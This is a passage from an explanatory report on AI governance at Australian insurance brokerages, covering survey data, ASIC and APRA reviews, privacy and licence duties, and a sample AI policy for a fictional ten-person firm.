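| Connective | More than 300 Australian mortgage and finance brokers; published February 2026 | 74% use or experiment with it | 3%, plus 11% with drafts | 96% |
| intelliflo, reported by Martin | Australian financial advice firms; May 2026 | More than 80% | Fewer than half | 37% |
| Financial Planning Standards Board, reported by ifa | Financial advice practices; April 2025 | 54% use or pilot it | 45%, of any kind | 17% |
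| ACT, reported by IA Magazine | American insurance agencies; published February 2026 | 63% use or experiment with it | 13%, plus 23% developing one | 79% |
| Liberty Mutual, reported by Independent Agent | Nearly 1,200 American agency principals and staff; 2026 | 65% used it in the past year | 18%, "well-defined" | 72% |
| Agency Universe Study, reported by Recamara and the Big “I” | American insurance agencies; 2026 | 46% or 54% | No figure | – |
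| RSA Insurance | 200 British insurance brokers; August 2023 | 80% | No figure | – |
| Open GI | 207 British broking firms; published May 2025 | 20% have implemented it | No figure | – |

In all five surveys that reported figures for both AI use and formal AI policies, more respondents used AI than had a policy. The pattern holds in two kinds of insurance survey and in surveys of mortgage broking and financial advice, despite their different sponsors and questions. Australian insurance brokerages are unlikely to be an exception, so NIBA's finding is plausible even without its questionnaire.

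The surveys agree less on whether most AI users lack a policy. Among mortgage brokers and American insurance agencies, the great majority of AI users lacked one, regardless of how the policies were split between users and non-users. The figures for financial advisers are less conclusive. If 49% of intelliflo's firms had a policy and 81% used AI, as many as 60% of the users could have had one. The American agencies do the work most like that of NIBA's members, which favours the more worrying reading of NIBA's "most". Australian advice firms are regulated more similarly, since they too need an AFSL or must work under someone else's.

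The percentages in the policy column do not reliably rank the groups by how prepared they are. Australian mortgage brokers, at 3%, are not necessarily six times less prepared than American insurance agents, at 18%, because many of the mortgage brokers work alone, while Liberty Mutual's figure can include several employees of one large agency. The 20% from Open GI and the 80% from RSA also cannot be averaged into a British rate of AI use. Comparisons over time are safest within one organisation's repeated surveys, such as Liberty Mutual's.

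Who takes part in a survey can affect its results more than any of this. *AI becomes embedded in cyber placements for Canadian brokers*, by Cueto, reports that every broker surveyed in Ontario by the cyber insurer BOXX Insurance in November 2025 used AI several times a day. These brokers placed cyber and technology insurance, so they were hardly typical of the trade. In the United States, Insurance Journal's *As Organic Growth Rate Slows* (2026) cites a study by the consultancy Reagan in which 84.2% of brokers with revenue above US$100 million had invested in AI in 2025, compared with 11.5% of those with revenue below US$1.25 million.

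Those figures cover spending on AI tools, and policies may follow a different pattern. A large broker usually has compliance staff who can write an AI policy, while a small agency may spend nothing on AI and still have employees with free chatbot accounts. If so, many of the firms with no AI rules could be among those that report the least spending on AI.

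## What regulators found when they examined licensed firms

For its October 2024 review, *Beware the gap*, ASIC sent notices to 23 licensed firms asking what they used AI for, what risks they had identified in each use and how they controlled those risks. It read the firms' policies and procedures, then met 12 of the firms to clarify their answers. A regulator can require a reply and ask for supporting documents, whereas a firm can ignore a survey or answer it from memory.

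One licensee's policy required staff to enter every AI model, meaning a program trained for a particular task, in a central register. While preparing its answer for ASIC, the firm discovered unregistered models and other breaches of its own procedures. In a survey, it could truthfully have reported having both a policy and a register, and the breaches could have gone unnoticed.

ASIC relied on the firms to list their own uses of AI and did not test how individual models had affected customers.

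### The firms in ASIC's review

ASIC picked the firms it thought most likely to be using AI. They came from banking, credit, general and life insurance, and financial advice. ASIC does not mention insurance brokers among them, and it warns that the sample does not represent these sectors or AI use in general.

The firms reported 624 uses of AI that were operating or in development in December 2023 and affected consumers directly or indirectly. ASIC defined AI broadly, and some of the models dated from 2000. Only 48 were generative AI, with 22 operating and 26 in development. Most of the others were older kinds of statistical model, which predicted, for example, whether a customer would take out a product or what price to charge.

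Three firms reported more than 100 AI uses each, while 11 reported fewer than six, including two that reported none. ASIC's size bands imply that the top three accounted for between about half and four-fifths of all uses. ASIC's percentages of uses therefore mostly describe a few firms, and its counts of firms are a better comparison for NIBA's survey.

About half of the 23 firms had added AI to their risk policies or written separate AI documents. This is ASIC's closest equivalent to NIBA's measure of a formal policy, but it includes some weak documents that covered only generative AI or stated principles without setting clear standards.

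Only 12 firms had AI documents that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as discrimination. Only ten had documents that covered telling consumers AI was involved, and some of these documents only prompted staff to consider whether to tell them. No firm appeared to have created a specific way for customers to challenge an AI model's output.

Most firms told ASIC that they had a "human in the loop" for most of their models. For some models, this meant that an employee made each decision using the model's output. For others, people only reviewed exceptions or tested the model from time to time.

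ASIC then compared the maturity of each firm's AI governance with how much it used AI:

| AI governance | Limited AI use | Significant AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Less mature | 9 firms | 2 firms |
| More mature | 4 firms | 8 firms |

ASIC was most concerned about the two firms that used AI significantly but had weak governance. It judged that the nine firms with little AI use and little governance did not currently present significant risk, but could if they expanded their use of AI. A brokerage with no AI policy could belong in either group, and NIBA's published figures don't show how many belong in each. ASIC's judgement about the nine may not apply to brokerages whose staff use chatbots, even occasionally, because the nine had only one very limited use of generative AI among them.

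Fourteen firms planned to increase their use of AI over the following year. Thirteen of them were also improving their governance or planning to, but only one appeared to have done so first. ASIC expected any gap between AI use and governance to widen because governance is slow to change.

The evidence for that forecast is incomplete. ASIC could date the AI uses, and 57% were less than two years old or still in development. But it left out models that firms had already retired, which makes growth in AI use look faster than it was. It also had no comparable history of the firms' policies.

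### Cases with and without a policy

In one ASIC case study, a lender had ten uses of AI but no AI strategy, no policies on designing or overseeing AI, and no risk rating for any of the ten. One use was a model, built on another company's platform, that scored how likely a customer was to default. A poor score could contribute to the lender refusing credit or offering less.

About ten months after the lender began using the model, an internal report to a senior committee described it as a "black box" whose scores nobody could explain. The report said staff had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the platform. Important documentation was missing and there was no proper monitoring. The lender kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. It still planned to expand its use of AI, and told ASIC it would otherwise be "left behind" by competitors.

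A written policy might have led someone to ask for an explanation of the scores before the model went into use. But a second licensee had a relevant policy and did not apply it to a model that directly affected people making insurance claims. The policy, adopted years after the model was introduced, required staff to consider telling consumers about AI. When ASIC asked how the firm had considered this for the model, it replied that it had weighed the pros and cons of disclosure when the model was new, but without a formal process, and that it had not applied the current policy to models already in use.

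The same thing could easily happen in a brokerage. An AI policy signed in 2027 that requires approval for new tools might not cover the chatbot accounts staff opened in 2024.

In the case closest to a broker's work, a firm used another company's AI model to index documents that claimants had sent in, which included sensitive personal information. The firm recognised that claimants might object but decided not to tell them specifically, relying instead on a privacy policy that said it shared data with third parties. The data stayed in Australia and people still assessed the claims, so ASIC presented the case as a difficult question of trust and did not call it a breach.

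### ASIC's work since the review

When it released the review, ASIC (2024) said it would keep monitoring how licensees used AI and would take enforcement action where appropriate. The aims in its corporate plan for the following year included improving AI governance and cyber security (ASIC, 2025). No repeat of the 23-firm review had surfaced by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether those firms' policies have caught up with their use of AI.

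ASIC's most direct message to brokerages since then was an open letter to all AFSL holders on 8 May 2026. ASIC (2026) warned that the newest AI models were making cyberattacks faster, larger and easier to carry out. It told licensees to install security updates promptly, review who has access to their systems, rehearse their response to an attack and manage the risks from suppliers. It also asked them to discuss the letter at their board and risk committees.

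The letter applies to every brokerage with its own licence, though few are likely to have a risk committee. ASIC said security measures should be proportionate to a business's size, nature and complexity, and cited its court case against FIIG Securities, which had to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures. The letter does not cover staff who put client information into a chatbot themselves.

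ASIC's August 2026 corporate plan includes monitoring whether banks' growing use of AI harms consumers (ASIC, 2026). Its planned insurance work covers life insurers' service and businesses that offer to help with home insurance claims, particularly after disasters. The plan's strategic priorities do not include a review of AI in insurance broking.

In the accompanying media release, ASIC (2026) said it would also examine how AI affects consumers and investors generally, a scope broad enough to include brokers' clients. iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts* reported that the review would concentrate on emerging uses of AI in banking.

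In its latest AI warning, ASIC released recordings of AI bots making sales calls to people about their superannuation, or retirement savings. It said AI lets the businesses behind such calls reach far more people (Recamara, *AI bots now cold-calling Australians about their super, ASIC warns*, 3 December 2026).

### What APRA found at insurers and banks

In late 2025 APRA examined AI at a selection of large banks, insurers and superannuation (retirement fund) trustees. APRA (2026) described the results in a letter to all the firms it regulates. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, date the letter to 30 April and call it APRA's first published set of expectations specifically about AI.

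All the firms were adopting AI, and some were moving from internal uses to customer-facing ones. But APRA found that few had put AI governance into practice. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about AI, and APRA thought they relied too much on suppliers' presentations. APRA's letter doesn't give the number of firms or any percentages, so "few" and "many" are as hard to interpret as NIBA's "most".

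APRA also found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases the firms relied mainly on policy instructions or on detecting misuse afterwards, rather than on technical restrictions to prevent it. For example, a bank might forbid staff to upload customer files to an outside chatbot but leave their computers able to do it. The firms APRA examined were among the largest financial firms in the country, with far more security staff than any small brokerage, so their experience is good evidence that a written rule is not enough on its own. It does not show how much unapproved use the rules prevented, because APRA did not report a comparison with firms that had none.

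APRA also found that some firms depended heavily on one supplier for several uses of AI, and that few had a well-tested plan for replacing an important supplier. Contracts often didn't cover matters such as changes to the model or to how the supplier handled data. Firms also struggled to identify the models and subcontractors behind the AI features in their ordinary software.

The problem is larger when many firms share a supplier. A brokerage that loses its AI tool for a day can read policies by hand. If hundreds of brokerages lose theirs in late June, when many Australian business policies come up for renewal, they will all be short of staff at once. Buying a second tool may not help, because it can run on the same underlying model as the first. A shared model could also repeat one misreading of a policy wording across the market, and comparing results from two products that use it might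 not reveal the error.

Before APRA's letter, NIBA (2025) had told its member brokers in its October 2025 magazine that APRA regarded reliance on the same AI providers as a major risk.

APRA has since added to its plans. In August, *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reported that APRA would require AI governance while keeping the overall regulatory burden broadly flat. On 12 November, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (Wood, 2026) reported that APRA's John Lonsdale had said two of its three concerns about AI had escalated. A day later, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reported that APRA's 2027 stress test, which models how financial firms would cope with a severe shock, will include disruption caused by AI for the first time, and that 80 of the top 100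 service providers were offshore.

### The October statement about regulators

In the summary of the NIBA article, San Jose did not say which regulators were preparing to look more closely at the industry or mention a particular review. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a review of AI use by insurance brokers.

The statement is easier to explain if "the industry" means insurance as a whole. APRA had said in April that it was finalising its plans to supervise AI risks, which included reviewing individual firms and talking to AI suppliers. ASIC had promised in August to pay more attention to AI. The Privacy Act change that Wood mentioned was also approaching, though a new legal duty doesn't mean that an inspection is planned. Lonsdale's comments and the reports of the stress test came after the statement, so they cannot have prompted it, even if APRA was already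 preparing them.

APRA's plans would affect brokers only indirectly. APRA oversees banks, insurers and most of the superannuation industry, and does not list brokers among the firms it regulates. But it expects insurers to know which outside firms their AI systems depend on. An insurer that receives AI-generated submissions from a brokerage, or gives the brokerage an AI tool, might therefore ask how the brokerage checks the results.

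ASIC regulates brokers and could already be questioning some of them about AI without having announced it. ASIC says its surveillances gather information about selected firms to identify emerging risks and test whether the firms comply with the law. The AI uses that firms listed for the 2024 report were ten months old when it was published. Nothing public gives a brokerage reason to expect an AI inspection on a particular date.

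### How far the findings apply to small brokerages

The figures from ASIC's 2024 review are not a sound basis for estimating how many small brokerages have an AI policy. ASIC chose firms that were likely to use AI, several of which had dozens of models, and its information dates from December 2023. Small brokerages usually have fewer specialist staff to write policies, which would make the share with a policy lower than ASIC's "about half". Three more years of AI use and published guidance would raise it, and ASIC's data does not show which effect is stronger.

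Governance lagged well behind AI use at two firms, both of which ASIC described as relatively small. This is consistent with small firms finding governance harder, but two firms are too few to establish it, and ASIC does not report how many of the other 21 were small.

The findings about suppliers apply more directly to small brokerages. In ASIC's sample, 13 of the 23 firms got at least half of their AI models from other companies, and four got all of them that way. Most small brokerages probably also rely entirely on suppliers, since few could build their own models. One licensee could not identify the technique behind all of its models, and told ASIC that suppliers were reluctant to share more than marketing material for fear of exposing their intellectual property. If a licensed firm answering to a regulator struggled to get these details, a brokerage of five people will have little chance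 of negotiating for them. It can still ask where a supplier stores client files, or choose a different product.

The law firm Gadens argues in *AI governance in focus* that APRA's letter contains lessons for other highly regulated businesses and that informal AI governance is ending. Law firms sell advice on this subject, and a small brokerage hardly needs the board reporting or specialist auditors that APRA expects of a large bank. Its owner may sit close enough to the staff to notice which tools they use. But the weakness APRA found in relying on instructions could be worse in a small firm, where staff may work on their own laptops and nobody manages the software.

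If ASIC reviewed broking as it reviewed the 23 firms, it would presumably send its notice to the licensee, and a licensee with a network of authorised representatives would have to find out what AI they were using. Some licensees in the 2024 review needed extra time just to list the uses within their own organisations, and ASIC suspected that some of them had no complete inventory. A licensee such as McLardy McShane Partners would have to collect answers from every company under its licence.

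## What the law requires and what a brokerage's AI policy would contain

No Australian law requires an insurance brokerage to have a document called an AI policy, so a brokerage that told NIBA it had none was not admitting to a breach. But licence duties and the Privacy Act apply whatever software a firm uses, so they govern much of what brokers do with AI. Some of those duties require working procedures, and a firm can hardly have procedures for an AI tool until it has decided whether to allow it.

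The federal government's AI guidance is voluntary for private firms. It includes the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's six practices, a template for an AI policy, and the earlier Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which DECA (2026), an industry body for digital businesses, endorsed in June. The government proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. Federal agencies must follow a separate AI policy, which does not bind brokerages.

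Voluntary guidance can still have consequences. A licensee can require its authorised representatives, by contract, to follow the guidance. A regulator deciding whether a firm took reasonable steps might also ask why the firm ignored free government advice.

### Duties that come with the licence

Under section 912A of the Corporations Act, a firm with an AFSL must do everything necessary to provide its services efficiently, honestly and fairly. It must have adequate resources and risk management systems, make sure its representatives are trained and competent, and take reasonable steps to ensure they obey financial services law. "Representatives" includes employees, directors and authorised representatives, so the firm's training and compliance duties cover an office assistant who uses a chatbot.

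None of this mentions AI. A client who is told the wrong flood excess gets the same poor service whether a broker or a program misread the policy. One such mistake would not necessarily breach the licence duties, but a firm that let staff send out unchecked comparisons for a year would struggle to defend its systems.

The Federal Court has already applied these general duties to cyber security, which the section does not name. In 2022 it declared that RI Advice, a licensee, had breached its duties on efficient, honest and fair service and on risk management, because its cyber security documentation and controls were inadequate across its network of financial advisers. The network had suffered nine cyber security incidents in six years. No similar Australian case about AI has surfaced. The same reasoning could apply to AI, although RI Advice's failure lasted for years and involved much more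 than a missing document.

NIBA's *Insurance Brokers Code of Practice* page says all brokers are subject to the same laws, whether they hold a licence or work under someone else's. But the duties in section 912A fall on the licensee. If an authorised representative puts claims files into a free chatbot, ASIC can ask the licensee what it did to prevent that.

### Professional indemnity insurance

Section 912B of the Act requires a licensee with retail clients to have arrangements for compensating them if its breaches cause them loss. This normally means professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims clients make against a firm over its professional mistakes. In general insurance, retail clients are individuals and small businesses that buy certain types of cover, such as home, car or travel insurance. A brokerage that arranges only large commercial policies may fall outside the requirement,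 but going without this insurance would be a considerable risk.

ASIC's guidance sets the minimum cover at A$2 million for a licensee that earns up to A$2 million from retail clients. Above that, the minimum roughly equals the licensee's retail revenue, up to A$20 million.

The compensation rules do not require an AI policy, but the brokerage's insurer may ask about AI at renewal. A brokerage must tell its insurer what it knows to be relevant. If the owner says the firm has an AI policy, but it is a template nobody has read, the insurer may have grounds to dispute a later claim.

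The insurer might also exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for professional liability and other policies. It is unclear how common such exclusions are in Australian brokers' own insurance, but brokers are better placed than most business owners to check. Their cyber insurance is also worth checking, because a professional indemnity policy often won't pay the firm's own costs of dealing with a data leak.

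### Client information and the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act protects personal information, meaning information about an identifiable individual. This includes a company director's date of birth but not the company's turnover. A sole trader's business finances may also be personal information.

Firms that the Act covers must follow the Australian Privacy Principles, which govern how they collect, use, disclose and protect this information. The Act generally covers businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million. A brokerage's turnover includes commissions and fees, but presumably not the premiums it collects and passes on to insurers. A brokerage that earned A$300,000 per employee would reach the threshold with ten employees.

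The exemption for smaller businesses is still in force, according to leymish/labs' *Privacy Act, 10 December 2026* (2026), a software company's guide from late October, although the government agreed in principle in 2023 to remove it. The exemption does not cover businesses that provide health services and hold health information, trade in personal information or work as Commonwealth contractors. Keeping a client's medical report does not make a brokerage a health service. On trading, the Act makes an allowance for businesses that disclose personal information only with consent or as the law requires. This matters to brokerages because sending client details to insurers and earning commission might look like trading in information.

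An exempt brokerage still has its licence duties and normally owes its clients confidentiality. It may also have promised insurers or its network that it would follow the privacy principles.

Australian Privacy Principle 1 comes closest to requiring covered firms to have rules on AI. A firm must take reasonable steps to put in place practices, procedures and systems that ensure it follows all the principles. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), says in *Australian Privacy Principle 1* (2025) that what is reasonable depends on the firm's size and resources, the sensitivity of the information and the harm that mishandling could cause. Cost or inconvenience alone is not an excuse. OAIC's examples include staff training, supervision, checks on contractors and regular reviews, and it suggests keeping a record of the steps taken.

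Those steps do not have to include a separate AI document. But if staff regularly use AI on client files and the firm's procedures do not cover it, the firm will have trouble arguing that the procedures are adequate.

OAIC's *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business* announced an October 2024 guide to how privacy law applies when firms choose and use commercial AI products. OAIC recommends that firms assess a product's privacy effects before adopting it and have policies and procedures for its use. As best practice, it also recommends keeping personal information, especially sensitive information such as health records, out of publicly available generative AI tools. This advice is not binding, but it makes it easy for a brokerage to justify banning staff from pasting claims files into free chatbots.

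Collecting too much information is another risk. RIMPA's *OAIC Updates Privacy Guidance on Personal Information Collection* (2026) reports that the OAIC included AI examples in its May update and stressed that firms should collect only what they reasonably need. An AI notetaker that transcribes a whole renewal call can easily collect more than that.

### NIBA's 2027 code

NIBA's new Insurance Brokers Code of Practice takes effect on 1 January 2027. On the code's web page, NIBA lists AI among the changes that brokers and clients will face by 2032 and says it wanted a code that would remain relevant. The page does not describe a separate duty concerning AI.

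The code's general standards would still apply to work done with AI. When NIBA introduced the draft in July, it said that record-keeping would move from good practice to an obligation. Brokers would therefore need to keep an adequate record of a policy comparison even if software produced the comparison. NIBA also said that brokers would commit to contacting clients 28 days before renewal.

The code binds brokers who have agreed to follow it. AFCA, the body that handles financial complaints, says on its *Insurance Brokers Code of Practice* page that the existing code covers dealings with individual and small business clients. A compliance committee monitors the code.

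NIBA had earlier supported six of an independent reviewer's 14 recommendations on the code and opposed or wanted to rework the other eight, partly because it thought some would clutter the code or prescribe too much (Wood, 2026, *NIBA backs tougher broker disclosure rules but rejects most Code review recommendations*). A long clause on chatbots would not have suited that approach, and it might have dated quickly, since the draft allowed up to five years between independent reviews.

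### The rule on automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, firms covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their public privacy policies. An automated decision is one that a computer program makes or substantially helps to make. According to OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), the rule applies when all three of these conditions hold:

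- The firm has arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect an individual's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that individual to do this.

A program's output is substantially related to a decision if it is a key factor in what a person decides. In OAIC's examples, a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline meets the first condition because staff rely on the score to choose whom to help first. A spreadsheet that only works out a person's age from their date of birth does not meet it.

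In September, the OAIC followed the issues paper with *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the OAIC's guidance covers spreadsheets with automated formulas as well as generative AI. The federal AI policy template excludes ordinary spreadsheet formulas, so a brokerage that used it to list its AI tools could miss a spreadsheet that scores its clients.

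The rule may still apply when a person makes the final decision. HopgoodGanim says the relevant factors include how heavily the person relies on the program, whether they can override it and how closely it is built into the process. The rule also applies to decisions made from 10 December with software a firm installed years earlier.

The meaning of "arranged for" matters to brokerages whose staff use their own chatbots. The OAIC says an employer may have arranged for a program if it "permits or directs" employees to use an AI chat tool for assessments that determine promotions. A brokerage that knows its brokers use private accounts to assess applicants, and says nothing, may have permitted it. If the owner doesn't know, it is less clear whether the brokerage has permitted it. The OAIC's guidelines are not binding regulation, as the Insurance Council of Australia (2026) noted in its submission,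 so a court could interpret "arranged for" differently.

The rule does not ban any use of AI or give clients a right to individual notice or human review. OAIC contrasts it with a Western Australian law, in force since July 2026, that requires the bodies it covers to notify people and let them ask for a human to intervene.

### The test applied to three uses

When a broker asks an AI assistant to turn notes into a renewal reminder, the assistant may use the client's name and policy details, but it doesn't help decide anything important about the client. HopgoodGanim says that drafting emails and summarising documents will not generally trigger the rule. The rule could apply if the broker pasted in an application, asked whether the brokerage should take the person on and sent the refusal that the assistant wrote, because the assistant would then have influenced the decision as well as worded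 it.

**Ranking clients for renewal calls.** A program scores clients by premium size, claims and how likely they are to leave, and brokers call the highest scorers first. For individual clients, the program uses personal information and directly determines the order of the calls, so disclosure depends on whether that order has a significant effect. It probably doesn't if every client gets a call in good time. But if brokers never reach the bottom of the list, some clients may renew cover that no longer suits them or let it lapse, which makes the case for disclosure much stronger.

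The same program might rank companies without triggering the rule, because the rule covers only decisions that affect an individual and use their personal information. Sole traders would be among the harder cases.

**Declining to seek cover.** A person with two recent burglaries applies for home insurance. The brokerage's software predicts that insurers will refuse. The broker relies on that prediction and turns the applicant away without asking any insurer. This use probably meets all three conditions. In its issues paper, the OAIC treats restricting access to financial products as clearly significant.

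The brokerage could argue that its refusal is less serious than an insurer's because the applicant can try another broker or an insurer. That argument might succeed for car insurance, which many companies sell directly, but less easily for cover that few insurers offer. ALFA International, a network of law firms, gives a similar example of tenant-screening software that filters out applicants or ranks them in a way that affects whether anyone considers them.

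A brokerage can't avoid the rule by never formally rejecting an application, because failing to make a decision counts as making one. The rule may therefore apply if the software moves low-scoring applications to a folder that nobody opens.

The result would differ if a broker judged the application unaided, or if the brokerage sent it to an insurer whose own program rejected it. In the second case, the insurer would normally be the firm that arranged for the program.

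### What the privacy policy must disclose

If a use meets the test, the privacy policy must state the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decision that programs make alone, and the kinds they substantially help a person to make. A brokerage could meet much of this with two sentences: "We use software to assess whether insurers are likely to accept applications for home insurance, based on the applicant's address, claims history and criminal record. A broker considers the result before deciding whether to seek quotes." The brokerage does not have to publish the program's code or trade secrets.

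*OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* (Rychkova and Kallenbach, 2026) puts the penalty for failing to meet the Act's transparency requirements at up to A$66,000. On 3 December, the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices under its new powers for the first time. Those notices cannot have concerned the new rule on automated decisions, because it had not yet started.

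Wood is partly right to suggest that the change may force brokerage principals to act. A covered firm has to find out what its programs do before it can tell whether its privacy policy is complete. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) recommends an audit of all programs used in decisions, including those from suppliers. But a brokerage that uses AI only to draft emails may have nothing to add to its privacy policy, which explains to clients what the firm does with their information. None of this requires an internal AI policy, which sets out what staff may do.

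### A policy for a ten-person brokerage

Yarraby is a fictional brokerage with an owner, six brokers and three support staff. It has its own AFSL and serves individuals and small businesses. It turns over A$3.4 million a year, so the Privacy Act covers it. It pays for an AI assistant in its office software and an AI product that compares policy wordings. Its AI policy might read as follows.

| Clause | Rule for staff | Main duties behind it |
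|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Use only the office assistant and the comparison tool for work, and only for the tasks on the list. Ask the operations manager about any other tool. You will have an answer within a week. | Risk management; privacy procedures |
| Data that stays out | Never enter health information, criminal records, tax file numbers, payment details or claims files. Leave names and addresses out of comparisons. | Privacy rules on use, disclosure and security; confidentiality |
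| Human checking | Read everything before it leaves the firm. Check every limit, excess and exclusion against the insurer's documents. No tool may send anything by itself. | Efficient, honest and fair service |
| Records | For any comparison or advice, save the documents used, the AI output, your corrections and your name. | NIBA's code; ability to show compliance |
| Disclosure | Ask before recording a call. If clients ask whether we use AI, tell them. Report any tool that scores or ranks people, so that we can check our privacy policy. | Privacy notices; automated-decision rule |
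| Supplier terms | We approve a tool only once we know where it stores data, who can see it, whether the supplier trains AI on it, how we delete it and how soon we will hear of a leak. | Privacy rules on security and overseas disclosure |
| Training | Complete one hour of training before using AI and one hour each year. | Training and competence of representatives |
| Incidents | Tell the operations manager the same day about any wrong upload or any AI error that reached a client. We will not discipline you for an honest, prompt report. | Data breach and licence breach reporting; insurance conditions |
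| Named owner | The operations manager runs this policy. The firm's owner approves it and deals with breaches. | Supervision |
| Review date | We review this policy every February, and after a serious incident or a change in the law or our tools. | Continuing duty to keep systems adequate |

The first clause requires an answer within a week because staff have little reason to make requests that could go unanswered for months. Yarraby also blocks free chatbots on its office computers, because APRA found that large firms relied too much on instructions alone. It can't block them on employees' phones.

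Removing names is a sensible precaution but doesn't always make information anonymous. In a small town, "joiner with a riverside workshop" may describe only one person. The data clause therefore applies to the approved tools as well. It also covers companies' claims files, which the Privacy Act may not protect.

Checking AI's work uses some of the time that AI saves. A Yarraby broker who spent ten minutes checking a policy review done with AI would still save at least 19 minutes, based on CBN's figures. Reading a routine email once is enough.

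The records clause excludes trivial uses of AI, such as correcting punctuation. Yarraby keeps records of AI use in advice and comparisons for seven years, the period ASIC requires for records of personal advice to retail clients.

No general rule requires a brokerage to tell clients whenever AI helped write an email, and clients would soon ignore a notice on every message. However, some states make it an offence to record a private conversation without the other parties' consent, so Yarraby asks for consent every time it records a call.

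Yarraby rejects any product whose supplier won't answer the questions in the policy. A firm that discloses personal information overseas generally remains accountable for what the recipient does with it. The firm's privacy policy must name the countries where recipients are likely to be, if practicable.

The incident clause requires same-day reports because several deadlines may follow, and an employee's delay can use up much of the time available to meet them. Under the Privacy Act, a firm that suspects a serious data breach has up to 30 days to assess it. If the breach is likely to cause serious harm, the firm must notify OAIC and the people affected as soon as practicable. The firm may also have to report a significant breach of its licence duties to ASIC within 30 days of learning of it. Professional indemnity policies usually require prompt notice of a possible claim and forbid the firm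 to admit liability without the insurer's consent.

The training hour uses an invented client file containing a medical report and a misleading AI summary. Staff must decide what to leave out and must find the error in the summary. In a firm of ten, this takes ten working hours a year. The review is in February to avoid the June renewals.

### One comparison under the policy

Elena runs a joinery business as a sole trader from a workshop beside a river. Her business insurance is due for renewal. Her current insurer quotes A$9,400 for the year and a rival quotes A$8,100.

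Elena's broker at Yarraby lists the cover she needs: flood, machinery, stock and injuries to visitors. The broker loads this list and both insurers' standard wordings into the comparison tool, but leaves out Elena's name, her address and an injured employee's medical report.

In the tool's output, both policies cover flood with an excess of A$5,000, so the rival looks like the same cover for A$1,300 less. The broker then checks the figures against the insurers' documents and finds that the rival's schedule for Elena raises the flood excess to A$25,000 because of the workshop's location. The tool's output missed this because the broker had left out the schedule, which has her name and address printed on it.

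The data clause protected Elena's privacy but made the comparison less accurate, so the check required by the checking clause had to catch the resulting errors. Yarraby could later approve the tool for schedules with the names and addresses removed, but a broker would still need to check the output.

The correction affects whether switching is worthwhile. Switching would save Elena A$1,300 a year but leave her A$20,000 worse off in any flood that did more than A$25,000 of damage. On average, it would save her money only if the chance of such a flood were below 6.5% a year (1,300 ÷ 20,000), or about one flood in 15 years. The workshop has flooded badly twice in the past 16 years, so the broker recommends staying with the current insurer. The broker explains the calculation and leaves the choice to Elena, who might still prefer the cheaper policy if she plans to move.

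The file now holds the wordings, both schedules, the tool's table and the broker's correction. If Elena later complains about a flood claim, Yarraby can show what it told her and why. The comparison probably falls outside the automated-decision rule, because the tool used little or no personal information and Elena made the decision. If the tool had ranked the insurers using her claims history, Yarraby would have had to reassess whether the rule applied.

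### Whether the rules need a separate document

Some brokers could reasonably say that existing duties are enough, because the law already requires competent service, supervision and care with personal information, whatever the tool. In Canada, the Insurance Council of Manitoba's *Navigating AI Responsibly in Manitoba’s Insurance Sector* (2025) similarly states that AI does not change licensees' professional obligations. A separate policy also takes time to maintain, and a firm that ignores its own policy may look worse than one that never wrote it. ASIC, for example, found a licensee breaching its own AI register.

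The duties describe what the firm must achieve but rarely tell an employee what to do. An assistant at Yarraby could know that the firm must act fairly and protect personal information, and still think it acceptable to summarise a claims file in a free chatbot, particularly if the account was password-protected. Firms therefore have to turn the duties into instructions. OAIC assumes in its guidance on procedures and training that they will do this, and the RI Advice case shows that a court may examine a licensee's documentation when its controls fail.

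The instruction doesn't have to be in a separate document, however. A brokerage could add the same ten rules to its privacy procedures and compliance manual, answer "no" when NIBA asked about a formal AI policy, and be no worse off legally than Yarraby. A covered brokerage whose staff use AI on client files without any such rules is in a weaker position, because it would have little evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. A page of notes might be enough for a sole operator, but a licensee with 190 businesses under its licence would need written rules that bind all of them and a way to check that they comply.

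## What goes wrong and whether written rules prevent it

Yarraby's ten rules are mainly meant to keep client information out of the wrong AI tools and to stop AI mistakes from reaching clients. Both kinds of failure have happened in Australia, at organisations that were far larger than a brokerage and already had relevant rules.

### Few public cases in broking

No public case of an Australian insurance broker's AI error had surfaced by early December 2026. In Britain, Hughes (2026) wrote in *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers* that the risk of AI agents going rogue in broking was still largely theoretical. Dru Corfield of SDV Fenchurch told Hughes that the firm had not yet seen a coverage dispute of that kind. Corfield was discussing software that acts on its own, so we can infer little from the remark about brokers who copy a wrong answer from a chatbot. Ventura and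 Gittleman warn American agencies in *5 Ways Insurance Agencies Can Reduce AI-Driven E&O Exposures* that inaccurate AI output could lead them to give bad advice, misdescribe cover or commit an insurer to a risk its guidelines exclude.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that brokers make few AI errors, because most such errors would go unnoticed. A client whose policy was wrongly described in a comparison finds out only by making a claim that depends on the wrong detail. If one client in ten claims each year, and one claim in 20 depends on that detail, only five of every 1,000 such errors would be discovered in a year. Even then, the client might not learn that AI was involved, and the broker's insurer might settle privately.

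Lawyers' AI mistakes are easier to spot than brokers' because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, while nobody routinely rechecks a broker's policy comparison. Courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases that AI made up. Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* reports that claims over AI are starting to appear against lawyers, 69% of whom now use generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier.

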